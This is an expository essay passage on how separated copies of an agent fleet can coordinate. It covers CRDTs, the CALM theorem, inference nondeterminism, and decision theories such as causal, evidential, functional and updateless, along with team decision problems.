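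Other designs let each machine accept its own inputs. *Conflict-free replicated data types* (CRDTs) store data so that anyone can combine the copies later, whatever order the changes arrived in. The simplest is a set that only grows. If copy 12 has recorded three living planets and copy 700 five others, the combined record contains all eight. To allow deletions, a designer can keep a second growing set of deleted items. *Keeping CALM* (Hellerstein and Alvaro, 2019) describes how Amazon used these two sets for shopping carts so that its servers could accept changes independently.

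The *CALM theorem* identifies which problems machines can solve in this way. The name stands for "consistency as logical monotonicity". A program $P$ is *monotonic* if more input never makes it withdraw an earlier output, so that

$$S \subseteq T \;\Rightarrow\; P(S) \subseteq P(T)$$

for any sets of inputs $S$ and $T$. By the theorem, machines can compute a consistent result without coordination if and only if the program is monotonic. Li and Lee (2025) give another proof in *A Preliminary Model of Coordination-free Consistency*.

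Hellerstein and Alvaro illustrate the difference with two similar problems for networks of machines. In a database, a *deadlock* occurs when task 1 waits for task 2 while task 2 waits for task 1. Once a machine finds such a circle, nothing it learns about other tasks can overturn that finding. *Garbage collection* means deleting objects from memory once a running program can no longer reach them by following references. A machine that has found no path to an object can't safely delete it, because a path may run through other machines.

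Rules for the fleet divide the same way. "If you find life, record that life exists" is monotonic, because no news from elsewhere could make the record wrong. "Revive the reef if no other copy has" is not monotonic, because a copy would have to hear from all the others before acting. Hellerstein and Alvaro add that monotonic programs are exactly those that don't need to know which machines are in the network. Such programs suit a fleet whose copies don't know which others have survived.

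Monotonic programs may still need messages, however, even though they need no coordination. In the theorem's standard proof, a program requires coordination if it has to send messages even when all the data is on one machine. If task 1's half of a deadlock is on one machine and task 2's half is on another, neither machine can detect the deadlock alone. CRDTs also give every machine the same data only after the machines have exchanged updates. Hellerstein and Alvaro write that merging is consistent "when and if the partition heals", but the fleet's partition never heals. The copies' records won't contradict one another, but each will remain incomplete.

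This is enough for some goals. The sender who wants both a forest and a reef to exist somewhere cares about the combined result of all the copies' actions, whether or not anyone ever lists it. In *Complete CALM* (2026), Hellerstein describes an election in which voters are cut off from one another. Each voter makes a choice that can't be undone, but no two ballots conflict because each voter controls only their own. He concludes that isolated machines can safely make irreversible choices if every choice has a single owner.

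### Dividing up a shared limit

Suppose the sender lets the fleet mine some planets whose status is doubtful, but no more than 10,000 in total. A safe rule gives each of the thousand copies an allotment of ten. If copy $i$ mines $s_i$ planets, its allotment is $a_i$ and the limit is $L$, then

$$\sum_i s_i \;\le\; \sum_i a_i \;\le\; L.$$

The limit holds whatever the copies find and however many of them are lost, as long as each obeys its own rule.

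An alternative rule would be "mine a doubtful planet only if the fleet has mined fewer than 10,000". This works while the copies can keep one shared count. Suppose the count stands at 4,000 when they lose contact. Each copy could then mine 6,000 more without breaking the rule by its own records, and the fleet's total could reach 6,004,000 without any copy noticing a violation. Online shops have the same problem when two customers buy the last item in stock. Hellerstein and Alvaro note that a shop can let this happen and send one of the customers an apology and a coupon. The copies could not make amends afterward in this way, because they would never learn that the fleet had exceeded its limit.

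Fixed allotments waste part of the limit. If half the copies find 20 suitable planets each and the other half find none, the fleet will mine only 5,000. If the sender expects this pattern, it can raise the allotments and accept a small risk. Suppose each copy independently has a 50% chance of finding 20 suitable planets and otherwise finds none. With allotments of 18, the fleet will mine 9,000 on average. It will exceed the limit only if at least 556 copies find planets, and the chance of that is less than one in 4,000. This calculation assumes that the copies' results are independent. If doubtful planets turned out to be common everywhere, every copy could use its full allotment and the fleet would mine 18,000.

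### When identical programs give different answers

A replicated state machine works only if the same program gives the same output for the same input. Large language models often fail this condition. Even when users set a model to pick the most likely next word every time, which removes deliberate randomness, identical requests can produce different texts.

The cause is rounding. Computers store most fractions to a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can affect the total. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and adding 100 to that gives 101. According to *LLM-42* (2026), servers process requests in batches to save time, and batch size can change the order in which the chips add numbers. The differences are usually too small to matter, according to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), but when two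 words are almost equally likely, a difference can change which ranks higher, and the rest of the text may change too.

In September 2025, researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, found that identical runs of a language model give different outputs mainly because batch sizes vary. Many had assumed the cause was the order in which parts of a chip finish. Willison (2025) quotes the researchers' explanation that batch size changes with the number of requests on a server, which is unpredictable. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026) reports that 1,000 identical runs produced 80 different outputs, and that all 1,000 matched once the calculation no longer depended on the batch. Morph, which sells a code-editing model, puts the overhead at about 34%.

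This remedy has limits that would matter to the fleet. *DiFR* (2025) notes that the remedy gives identical results only if the model, the software that runs it and the type of device all stay the same. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) lists, among the causes of divergence, differences in chip design and in how the work is divided between chips. Storing more digits reduces the differences but doesn't guarantee identical results, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025).

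Copies that replace their hardware many times may end up with different chips, which can round numbers differently. Copy 12 and copy 700 could then have identical values, records and evidence, and still choose different galaxies when two look almost equally good. If copy 12 predicted copy 700's choice by running their shared program, it would be wrong in such a case. A sender can prevent this by using whole-number arithmetic for decisions that have to match, since adding whole numbers involves no rounding. Simple rules such as "choose the first galaxy in the catalogue" also avoid near-ties. Rounding the scores before comparing them would not solve the problem, because a score can fall close to the point where it rounds up or down.

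### Agreeing on data and wanting the same things

These theorems concern data and protocols (the rules by which processes exchange messages and produce outputs), not what an agent wants. Two rival banks can keep consistent records of the transfers between them while each tries to take the other's customers. And copies with the same values may not need to produce the same output, as with the forest and the reef.

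Computer scientists call a failure *Byzantine* if the faulty process may send any messages it likes, including lies. According to *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems*, processes that can't sign their messages can reach agreement if fewer than a third of them are faulty, but not otherwise. While a fleet of a thousand copies was in contact, it could therefore make joint decisions even if the values of 333 copies had drifted and those copies lied to the others. But outvoting a copy doesn't restore its values, and after separation the others can't outvote it, because it controls its galaxy alone.

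The theorems are also about what a program can guarantee in every case, whereas an agent may be satisfied with a good chance. Suppose a joint attack is worth 1 to the generals, a lone attack is worth −10, and the messenger gets through 99% of the time. One general sends a single message and attacks at dawn regardless, and the other attacks if the message arrives. Their expected gain is $0.99 \times 1 - 0.01 \times 10 = 0.89$, compared with 0 if they insist on certainty and never attack.

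## Whether one copy's choice bears on another's

A general who will settle for a good chance of success has to estimate how likely the other general is to attack. If the other general is an exact copy of him, that likelihood depends on his own decision, since whatever persuades one of them will persuade the other. Philosophers disagree about whether he should take this into account. The question matters most when two agents would both do well by helping each other, but each would do better by accepting help and giving none.

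### The prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy

Suppose the sender gave the copies the goal "my own happiness". Before launch, copies 12 and 700 sit in identical sealed rooms, and each decides whether to share its supplies with the other (cooperate) or keep them (defect). They can't communicate and will never meet again. The table shows how much happiness each would get, with copy 12's amount first.

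| | Copy 700 cooperates | Copy 700 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Copy 12 cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Copy 12 defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, with the same payoffs as in *Superrational types* (Tohmé and Viglizzo, 2018). Copy 12 gets more by defecting, whatever copy 700 does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if copy 700 cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if copy 700 defects. The same is true for copy 700. But if both defect, each gets 1 instead of the 3 they would get if both cooperated.

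Under *causal decision theory*, an agent chooses the action that it expects to cause the best results. Nothing copy 12 does can affect the other room, so it treats the probability $q$ that copy 700 cooperates as fixed. Cooperating is worth $3q$ and defecting is worth $5q + (1-q) = 1 + 4q$, which is always more, so a causal copy defects.

Under *evidential decision theory*, an agent should choose the action it would be happiest to learn it had chosen. If copy 12 learned that it had cooperated, it could infer that copy 700 had too, and would expect a payoff of 3. If it learned that it had defected, it would expect 1, so a copy that follows this theory cooperates.

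*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposes that an agent should think of its decision as the output of a mathematical function and ask which output would give the best results. It compares two agents who reason alike to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Both give 7336 for 6288 + 1048, though neither influences the other. Copies 12 and 700 compute the same function, so if it outputs "cooperate", both cooperate. A copy that follows this theory therefore cooperates. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) sums up the theory as choosing how you would like every instance of your decision function to behave.

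Let $V$ be the value of the outcome, $A$ the agent's action and $F$ the output of its decision function. Write $do(X=x)$ for setting $X$ to $x$ and changing only what depends on $X$. The three theories maximize different quantities:

$$\text{causal: } E[V \mid do(A=a)], \qquad \text{evidential: } E[V \mid A=a], \qquad \text{functional: } E[V \mid do(F=a)].$$

Evidential and functional agents can disagree when an action is a sign of something that doesn't depend on anyone's reasoning. In an example that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss, a lesion makes people love smoking and almost always gives them a fatal cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. Smoking would be evidence of the lesion, so an evidential agent seems bound to give it up, although quitting can't remove the lesion. A functional agent smokes, because whether it has the lesion doesn't depend on how it decides. Some defenders of the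 evidential theory reply that anyone who notices the urge to smoke already has evidence of the lesion, and that smoking adds no more.

### The argument for cooperating

Distance makes no difference to the case for cooperating. Suppose copies 12 and 700 are deterministic programs running 14 billion light years apart with identical inputs. If copy 12 tried to outwit copy 700 by thinking of the most unusual number it could, copy 700 would think of the same one. Leslie (1991) imagines a double of himself in the other half of the universe. If he wants a bird killed over there, he only has to throw a stone at one here. He calls this "quasi-causing" and considers it as good as real causation for getting things done.

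For the two copies, the argument runs as follows.

1. Copies 12 and 700 run the same deterministic program on the same inputs.
2. Such a program always gives the same output for the same input, so the copies will either both cooperate or both defect.
3. Copy 12 gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect.
4. An agent should choose the action that goes with the best result, given everything it knows, even if the action doesn't cause all of that result.
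5. So copy 12 should cooperate.

Causal theorists can accept everything here except the claim that an action gets credit for results it doesn't cause.

Superrationality, the idea that someone who thinks as I do will choose as I do, extends this argument to larger groups. Hofstadter (1985) presented it as a series of puzzles for rational strangers. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* gives a version in which 20 people each send in a C or a D. Each C gives every other player $2, and each D gives its sender $5. If everyone sends D they get $5 each, and if everyone sends C they get $38 each. Someone who sent the only D would get $43. Hofstadter thought that players who knew they were all equally rational would all send C. He compared them to schoolchildren dividing 507 by 13, who all get the same answer because they work it out rather than choose it.

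Oesterheld explains why a copy can't do better by exempting itself from a rule of cooperation. Copy 12 would favour the rule "everyone cooperates except copy 12" because it is copy 12, but the same reasoning would lead copy 700 to make an exception for copy 700, so both would defect.

Tohmé and Viglizzo turn superrationality into a definition. If $\pi_i$ is player $i$'s payoff, an action $a^*$ is superrational if

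$$\pi_i(a^*,\dots,a^*) \ge \pi_i(a,\dots,a)$$

for every player $i$ and every action $a$. In other words, the players consider only outcomes in which they all act alike, and pick the best of those. This selects cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. It can select nothing at all when the players' situations differ. If two people want to spend the evening together, but one prefers boxing and the other ballet, no shared choice is best for both.

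### The causal theorist's reply

Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, holds that it is rational to defect even if the two players are certain to choose alike. On his view, copy 12's choice has no effect on what copy 700 does, and copy 12 does better by defecting whether copy 700 cooperates or defects. Anyone who could see into both rooms and wanted the best for copy 12 would tell it to defect.

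In Newcomb's problem, a player sees $1,000 in a transparent box and may take either a closed box alone or both boxes. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put $1 million in the closed box if she expected the player to leave the $1,000, and nothing otherwise. The expected payoff, calculated evidentially, is $990,000 for taking only the closed box and $11,000 for taking both. A causal theorist takes both, because the choice cannot change what is already in the closed box. Lewis points out that a prisoner's dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side, in which each player's choice serves as the prediction of the other's.

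People who take one box usually end up richer, and they ask why causal theorists aren't rich if they are so clever. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), Lewis answers that he never had a chance at the million, because the predictor had kept it for people who would choose irrationally. But he concedes that this won't persuade an evidential theorist. If the predictor announced that she would reward whatever choice was irrational by evidential standards, her announcement would make that choice good news and therefore rational by those standards, so she could never carry out her plan. Evidential theorists can thus consistently deny that a predictor could reward irrationality in this way, and Lewis calls the result a standoff.

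One answer to the causal theorist is that the calculation uses results the copy shouldn't expect. If copy 12 puts the chance that copy 700 cooperates at one-half, it values cooperating at 1.5 and defecting at 3, but it will get 3 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects. A causal theorist can reply that the figures only measure how much better one action is than the other with everything outside the agent's control held fixed, and aren't forecasts. This is consistent, but it means that copy 12 would reliably choose the action after which it ends up with less.

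Another answer is for the agent to act before it is copied. Oesterheld considers a selfish causal agent that learns someone will copy it tonight and make the copies play the donation game tomorrow. It should find a way to commit itself to cooperating, because a change made now will cause every copy to cooperate. Yudkowsky and Soares think a theory of rational choice can't be right if, by its own standards, agents should stop using it. Some causal theorists accept that their theory has this consequence and say that what is rational before the copying may differ from what is rational afterwards.

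The sender can avoid the dispute. Both sides agree that an agent about to be copied should make its copies cooperate if it can, so the sender should program them to do so before launch. The theories conflict only if the sender leaves the copies to decide for themselves whether to cooperate, or if the copies meet a dilemma that the sender's instructions don't cover.

### When copies face the dilemma

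Copies that still share impartial values don't face this dilemma. Suppose copies 12 and 700 both care about their total happiness, which is 6 if both cooperate, 5 if only one does and 2 if neither does. Copy 12 should cooperate whatever copy 700 does, and even a causal decision theorist would agree.

The choice of decision theory can still affect how well such copies coordinate. In the earlier game with red and green buttons, the players earned more if both pressed green than if both pressed red, and nothing if they pressed different buttons. If two copies played it, a causal copy that was confident its twin would press red would press red too. An evidential copy would press green, because it would expect its twin to do the same.

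Purely selfish copies don't face the dilemma after separation either, because copy 12 can do nothing for copy 700's happiness. Separated copies can face it only if they want different things and each wants something to happen in the other's galaxy. Suppose both copies' values have drifted. Copy 12 now wants as many forests as possible anywhere in the universe, and copy 700 wants as many reefs as possible. But copy 12's galaxy is full of warm seas and copy 700's is full of rainy continents, so with the same effort, each can create either one of what it wants or three of what the other wants.

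If each copy pleases itself, copy 12 gets one forest and copy 700 gets one reef. If each helps the other, each gets three. If one pleases itself while the other helps it, the first gets four and the helper gets none. Neither will ever see what the other did. Under causal decision theory, each copy should please itself. The case for helping depends on how similarly the two copies still reason.

### Copies that have grown apart

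Copies that have lived in different galaxies for a billion years are no longer exact twins. Return to the first table, and let $p$ be the probability that copy 700 makes the same choice as copy 12, whichever that is. For an evidential reasoner, cooperating is worth $3p$ and defecting is worth $p + 5(1-p) = 5 - 4p$. It should cooperate if

$$3p > 5 - 4p, \quad \text{that is, if } p > \tfrac{5}{7} \approx 71\%.$$

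At 90%, cooperating is worth 2.7 and defecting 1.4. At 60%, cooperating is worth 1.8 and defecting 2.6.

Agents that use functional decision theory can make a similar calculation. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) considers two agents whose decisions are 80% correlated. If one supposes that its decision function outputs "cooperate", it gives the other an 80% chance of cooperating. The same agent defects against one that doesn't share its decision function at all.

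The threshold depends on the payoffs. Lewis shows that when helping costs the helper $r$ times as much as it gives the other player, evidential reasoners should help if the probability of a match is above

$$\frac{1+r}{2}.$$

The amount a player gives up has to be the same whatever the other player does, which is true for the forests and reefs but not for the first table. In the forests and reefs case, each copy gives up one to provide three, so $r$ is one-third and the threshold is two-thirds. With $1,000 at stake against $1 million, the threshold is only 50.05%, so even a very poor replica would be enough.

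Copies don't need the same memories to make the same choice. Oesterheld describes near-copies who differ only in one childhood memory, or who read the same letter in different typefaces. They will almost certainly choose alike, because these differences play no part in their reasoning. Copies should keep agreeing for longer on choices that depend on abstract arguments than on choices that depend on their own experiences. But new hardware, new concepts or encountering arguments in a different order could eventually change how a copy handles the dilemma itself.

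Suppose each copy has a one-in-a-billion chance per year of a change that makes its choice a coin toss. If $s$ is the probability that neither has changed, they will choose alike with probability $s + (1-s)/2$, since a coin toss still produces a match half the time. An evidential copy that knew only these odds would cooperate as long as this probability was above five-sevenths, which requires $s$ to be above three-sevenths. It would stop cooperating after about 420 million years, when $s$ falls below that level.

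But changed copies might not choose at random. Let $m$ be the probability that copy 700 still reasons the way copy 12 does and so makes the same choice. Using the payoffs from the first table, the next table gives the value of $m$ above which copy 12 should cooperate.

| What copy 700 does if it no longer mirrors copy 12 | Cooperate if $m$ is above |
|---|---|
| Always defects | 1/3 (33%) |
| Tosses a coin | 3/7 (43%) |
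| Always cooperates | 1/2 (50%) |
| Does the opposite of copy 12 | 5/7 (71%) |

The threshold is higher when the partner always cooperates than when it always defects, because copy 12 can gain more by defecting against a cooperator. Against a partner that always defects, copy 12 risks losing only 1 by cooperating. So a copy has to estimate both how likely the others are to have changed and how they behave if they have.

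Functional agents also need to know which other systems compute the same function, and Yudkowsky and Soares say that working this out from observation is perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. If copy 700 has rewritten its program for new chips, for example, it might reach the same answers by different steps. Functional agents must also imagine their decision function giving an output that it doesn't give, which is like imagining that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares have no general method for this, though they note that mathematicians often reason sensibly about claims that may turn out to be impossible.

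### Agents that can see how similar they are

Agents can cooperate without settling any of this if each sees a reliable measure of how similar they are. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues study two owners who each submit a program to play a prisoner's dilemma. Their main example uses the same payoffs as the forests and reefs (4, 3, 1 and 0). Each program receives a number measuring how different the two programs are, and cooperates if the number is no higher than a threshold its owner has chosen. The number is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1.

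If both owners set a threshold of 1, both programs always cooperate. Suppose one owner lowers its threshold by 0.1. The gap is now 0.1, so its program receives a number between 0.1 and 1.1 and cooperates only if the number is at most 0.9, which happens 80% of the time. The other program still has a threshold of 1 and cooperates 90% of the time. The first owner gains 0.2 by giving less help but loses 0.3 by receiving less, so it would have done better to keep its threshold at 1. Even a causal theorist would agree, because here the owner's choice affects what the other program does.

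Oesterheld and colleagues prove that with a suitable measure of difference, such programs can sustain any outcome that gives each player more than the other could limit it to. They also tested whether neural networks could learn to cooperate this way in a more complicated game, where full cooperation scored −1 and full defection −5. Networks that started from random settings ended up defecting. When the researchers pretrained each network to do well against both copies of itself and random opponents, 26 of 28 pairs learned to cooperate partially, and the average score across all 28 was about −2.8.

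Separated copies have no such measure of their similarity. They could compare their programs before losing contact, but the comparison would become more out of date every year. If copy 700 later decided to defect more often, copy 12 would see no change in their measured similarity, so copy 700 would have no causal reason to hold back.

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave language models similarity scores in a prisoner's dilemma. Without a score, eight of the nine models almost always defected. Six cooperated more as the score rose, and always cooperated once it reached a threshold between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini always defected, even at 100%, often because it treated the other player's decision as something it couldn't affect. When models considered what a non-matching partner would do, they usually assumed it would defect, and only occasionally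 that it would do the opposite.

Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to the similarity scores even when the prompt said that the score came from comparing random dice rolls or coin tosses. Models that judged their own similarity to another model from its explanations tended to give high scores. On a test of expert knowledge, they rated themselves as quite similar to models whose answers mostly differed from theirs. A copy that used old records to judge how similar it still was to copy 700 might also overestimate the similarity.

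### A compromise between different values

The copies that wanted forests and reefs had an obvious way to help each other, but a thousand drifted copies might all want different things. Oesterheld's proposal deals with a still larger problem, because he thinks the universe, or a collection of universes, probably contains many agents who reason alike about such dilemmas but want different things and can never meet. If one of them takes the others' values into account, this is evidence that the others do the same.

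In his simplest model, $n$ agents always make the same choice. Each can produce an amount of value $b_{\text{own}}$ for itself, or $b_{\text{other}}$ for each of $k$ agents picked at random. If they all help others, each can expect help from $n \times k/n = k$ agents. So it should help if

$$k\,b_{\text{other}} > b_{\text{own}}.$$

Its own values get no priority. It doesn't need the agents it helps to be the ones who help it, either.

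Real situations are less symmetrical, and "cooperate" may not name a clear action. Oesterheld therefore suggests that every agent pursue the same compromise, a weighted sum of all their utility functions:

$$u^* = \sum_i \lambda_i u_i.$$

A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi shows that a compromise between agents must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of their utilities if it ranks gambles consistently and never goes against a preference they all share. If results in different places add up, as numbers of forests and reefs do, each copy can apply the compromise to its own galaxy without knowing what the others are doing. This doesn't work for a goal like having at least one reef somewhere, because the value of a reef then depends on whether another copy has made one.

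The weights $\lambda_i$ are harder to choose. If one copy counted its own values double, copies that reason like it would do the same. Each would then refuse to give up one unit of what it wanted even if that provided 1.9 units of what another wanted, and all would miss gains they could have had. Setting the weights equal does not guarantee fairness, because utility functions have no natural unit. Multiplying one by 100 leaves its owner's preferences unchanged but makes it count 100 times as much in the sum.

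One remedy is to rescale every utility function so that its worst outcome scores 0 and its best scores 1. Oesterheld objects that this can leave some agents worse off than they would be without a compromise. Suppose copy 12 wants one thing so much that everything else scores close to 0, but that thing is almost never possible. The compromise would then nearly always favour the other copies. He prefers weights that give everyone the same expected gain, but he hasn't settled how to measure the gain. He also recommends fixing the weights before anyone learns whom they will favour, since a copy that learns it will lose out will want to change them.

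Every copy carries a record of the launch values, so copy 700, which has drifted, knows what an unchanged copy wants. But an unchanged copy doesn't know what copy 700 now wants, and can help it only by guessing which way values tend to drift. Oesterheld's other agents don't have this problem. If no other copy can guess copy 700's new values, none can help it, and it gains nothing by helping them. The sender might also dislike the bargain. It would get some of what it wants from galaxies whose copies had drifted, but loyal copies would have to use part of their own galaxies for goals the sender never wanted.

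### How far the correlation extends

Close copies probably make similar choices, but they have little to trade because they want nearly the same things. Copies whose values have changed have more to trade, but whatever changed their values may also have changed their reasoning. Oesterheld replies that a method of making decisions can go with almost any values, just as people with opposite tastes can all use arithmetic. He does not measure how strongly such agents' choices are correlated, and many of his arguments assume perfect correlation.

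He also argues that weak correlations can be enough in a very large universe. If one agent's cooperation makes each of a billion others one percentage point more likely to cooperate, it can expect ten million more of them to cooperate. But large numbers help only if many agents' help goes to the same values, so they don't help a fleet whose copies all want different things. Suppose each of a thousand copies can give up one unit to provide three for another copy picked at random. If copy 12's cooperation makes each of the others one percentage point more likely to cooperate, about ten more will, but each has only a one-in-999 chance of picking copy 12. Copy 12 therefore gives up one unit for an expected gain of 0.03. To gain overall, it would need to make each of the others more than about 33 percentage points more likely to cooperate, however many copies there were.

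An agent's reasons also matter because, as Oesterheld notes, acting for a particular reason gives it no evidence about agents who don't accept that reason. If copy 700 has become a causal theorist, copy 12's superrational cooperation is no evidence that copy 700 will cooperate. Careful thinkers don't reliably agree on these questions. In a survey that Oesterheld cites, about 30% of professional philosophers would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem and about 20% would take only one.

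Even accurate information about the others can undermine cooperation. In one of Oesterheld's examples, a postal worker who predicts answers almost perfectly tells a player in the donation game that 18 of the other 19 will defect. The player's own choice is then no longer much evidence about theirs, so an evidential reasoner defects. The others hear similar news and reason the same way, so the prediction comes true. Oesterheld concludes that "lack of knowledge is evidential power". Separated copies can't receive such news, but copy 12 might get similar information by simulating copy 700. If the simulation cooperated, copy 12 would be tempted to defect, unless it had settled its policy before seeing the result.

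The simulation might be wrong anyway, since copy 12 has only an outdated version of copy 700's program. Copy 12 can compare its reasoning with its launch version's, and if a billion years have changed nothing, this is some evidence that the same safeguards have worked in other copies. But that is a single case, and a copy whose reasoning had changed might make the comparison badly. If copy 12 creates reefs for copy 700, it will never learn whether copy 700 created forests in return or still thinks about such choices the same way.

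## Choosing one policy for all copies in advance

If all copies follow one plan that covers every situation any of them might meet, they don't have to guess how similar they still are. The sender can choose this plan before launch by asking which one would give the best result overall. Under updateless decision theory (UDT), each copy reasons as if it were still before launch, even after it has explored its own galaxy.

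### Two versions of the theory

Dai introduced the theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). He treats an agent as a program $S$ that receives an input $X$, made up of all its memories and observations, and returns an output $Y$. The world is a larger program that runs $S$ in one or more places. Copies that receive the same input return the same output, so the agent works out what would happen in the whole world if $S$ returned $Y$ for $X$ wherever it ran.

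An agent can't usually work this out with certainty, so Dai gives it a "mathematical intuition", a procedure that estimates how likely each possible history of the world is. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the theory out in symbols. Let $U(E)$ be the value of history $E$, and $M(X,Y,E)$ the estimated probability of $E$ if the agent answers $X$ with $Y$. The original version, UDT 1.0, returns the output $Y$ that maximizes

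$$\sum_E M(X,Y,E)\,U(E).$$

Dai later proposed UDT 1.1, which evaluates whole policies. Let $f(X)$ be the output that policy $f$ prescribes for input $X$, and $M(f,E)$ the probability of $E$ if the agent follows $f$. UDT 1.1 finds

$$f^* = \arg\max_f \sum_E M(f,E)\,U(E)$$

and then returns $f^*(X)$. In other words, UDT 1.0 looks at its input and chooses a response to it. UDT 1.1 sets its input aside, chooses the best policy, and only then looks up what that policy prescribes.

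An updateless agent can still learn from evidence. In one of Dai's examples, an agent draws balls from an urn that holds five red and five white balls, and scores points for accurately stating the chance that the next ball is red. The best policy is to answer 50% at first, 4/9 after one red ball and 3/8 after two. An ordinary reasoner would give the same answers, but the updateless agent still counts what its policy achieves in worlds that its observations have ruled out.

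### Two numbered copies

Dai found a flaw in UDT 1.0 by considering an agent that has just learned it is one of two copies, numbered 1 and 2. Each copy knows its own number and must choose A or B without communicating. Each gets $10 if their choices differ and nothing otherwise. Both copies want to maximize the total.

Under UDT 1.0, copy 1 asks what would happen if the program answered "1" with A. This depends on how the program answers "2", and the theory doesn't settle what one answer implies about the other. If copy 1 assumes that the other copy will always match it, both options look worthless. If it assumes that the other copy will always do the opposite, both options look equally good, so it picks A because A comes first in the alphabet. Copy 2 reasons the same way and also picks A, so they get nothing.

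UDT 1.1 compares the four possible policies.

| Policy | Copy 1 chooses | Copy 2 chooses | Each gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | A | A | $0 |
| AB | A | B | $10 |
| BA | B | A | $10 |
| BB | B | B | $0 |

The policies AB (copy 1 chooses A and copy 2 chooses B) and BA (the reverse) are equally good, but both copies have to follow the same one. If copy 1 followed AB and copy 2 followed BA, both would choose A and lose. Because they run the same program, they can both pick whichever of the best policies comes first alphabetically, which is AB.

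The same method works for a thousand copies and a thousand tasks. There are $10^{3000}$ policies, of which about $4 \times 10^{2567}$ give every task to exactly one copy. If the program takes the first of these in numerical order, each copy does the task with its own number.

### Whether UDT 1.0 really fails

One defence of UDT 1.0 is that it leaves the mathematical intuition $M$ open, so a designer can choose one that works. If copy 1 is certain that copy 2 will choose B, and copy 2 is certain that copy 1 will choose A, both choose correctly. The objection is that the designer chose this $M$ by working backwards from the right answer, and a different $M$ would make UDT 1.0 fail just as reliably.

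A better defence sets conditions on $M$ that don't mention the right answer. Each copy must be certain of what would follow from each of its options. Its prediction for the option it takes must be correct. Its prediction for the other option must match what would have happened if someone had forced it to take that option and left the other copy alone. In Dai's example, only two versions of $M$ meet these conditions, and the copies win with either one.

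But these conditions only ensure that the copies reach a Nash equilibrium, and some equilibria are worse than others. In the game with red and green buttons, two copies that are each certain the other will press red also meet all the conditions, and they miss the better result. It is also hard to see why $M$ should assign certainty to any outcome here, since it is supposed to be a general procedure for estimating what will happen, and a copy with no information about the other's choice should be unsure. UDT 1.0 can therefore win Dai's game, but the theory doesn't ensure that it will.

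The difference between the versions is clearer in another game, where someone tells each of two copies which of two buttons to press and may give them different instructions. They get $500 if both obey, $100 if only one does and nothing if neither does, so obeying is better whatever the other copy does. If the copies act only on what they can prove, a UDT 1.0 copy told to press button 1 looks for a proof of what it will get if every copy with that instruction obeys. It finds none, because the payoff also depends on how a copy responds to the other instruction. A UDT 1.1 copy can easily prove that the policy "always obey" earns $500.

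### Teams with one goal and different information

Economists had studied a similar problem for decades. *Team problems and stochastic programming* (2025) lists Jacob Marschak's 1955 paper on the theory of teams and Roy Radner's 1962 paper on team decision problems. *On Team Decision Problems with Nonclassical Information Structures* (Malikopoulos, 2021) describes a team as a group whose members have the same objective but different information. In a *static* team, no member's decision affects what another observes. Copies that have lost contact and each have one decision to make are a static team.

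Meshram (2021), in *Role of Externally Provided Randomness in Stochastic Teams and Zero-sum Team Games*, states the problem in terms of costs. In terms of value, let $\xi$ be the state of the world, $y_i$ what member $i$ observes, and $\gamma_i$ the rule that turns this observation into an action. The team chooses the rules that maximize

$$E\left[u\big(\gamma_1(y_1),\dots,\gamma_N(y_N),\xi\big)\right].$$

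UDT 1.1 solves the same problem if each copy's input includes its serial number, because a single policy then contains a rule for every copy. In what Malikopoulos calls the *designer's approach*, someone chooses all the rules before any member has observed anything.

Another method, the *common information approach*, uses an imaginary coordinator who knows only what all the members know and gives each member a rule for using its private information. According to *Common Information Approach for Static Team Problems with Polish Spaces* (2023), this turns the team's problem into one with a single decision-maker. Separated copies all know what was in their records at launch, so each can work out what the coordinator would have told everyone. If the sender later broadcasts an order that is certain to reach every copy, the copies can add it to what they all know.

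A plan is *person-by-person optimal* if no member can improve the result by changing its own rule alone. *When Does Selfishness Align with Team Goals?* (2025) describes this as the team version of a Nash equilibrium. The best plan always has this property, but so do some bad ones. In the earlier example, two copies must both choose the better of two projects, A and B. If each copy's evidence is right 60% of the time, they succeed 36% of the time by following it and 50% of the time by both always choosing A. But if only one copy switches to always choosing A, they succeed 30% of the time, so neither has a reason to switch alone. A sender who improved the copies' rules one at a time could therefore get stuck at 36%.

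Radner found conditions under which this can't happen. According to *Optimal Solutions to Infinite-Player Stochastic Teams and Mean-Field Teams* (2018), his theorem requires the cost to be a smooth, convex function of the members' actions, shaped like a bowl with a single lowest level. Under some further technical conditions, a plan that no small adjustment would improve is then the best plan overall. The theorem might apply to how much fuel each ship should carry, but not to the choice between a forest and a reef, because there are no options in between.

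Meshram also proves that when each member of a team can have its own rule, random numbers unrelated to the state of the world can't improve the team's best result, whether or not the members share them. Copies without serial numbers all have to use the same rule, which is why tossing coins could help the two copies in the penny game choose differently. Meshram notes that in such symmetric teams the best rule may involve chance.

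Marschak and Radner also studied how much information a team should gather when gathering more takes longer, according to *A Theory of Information Architecture for Networked Decisions* (2026). The sender has this problem before launch, because more years of research would improve the policy, but galaxies keep moving out of reach in the meantime.

### How hard the best policy is to find

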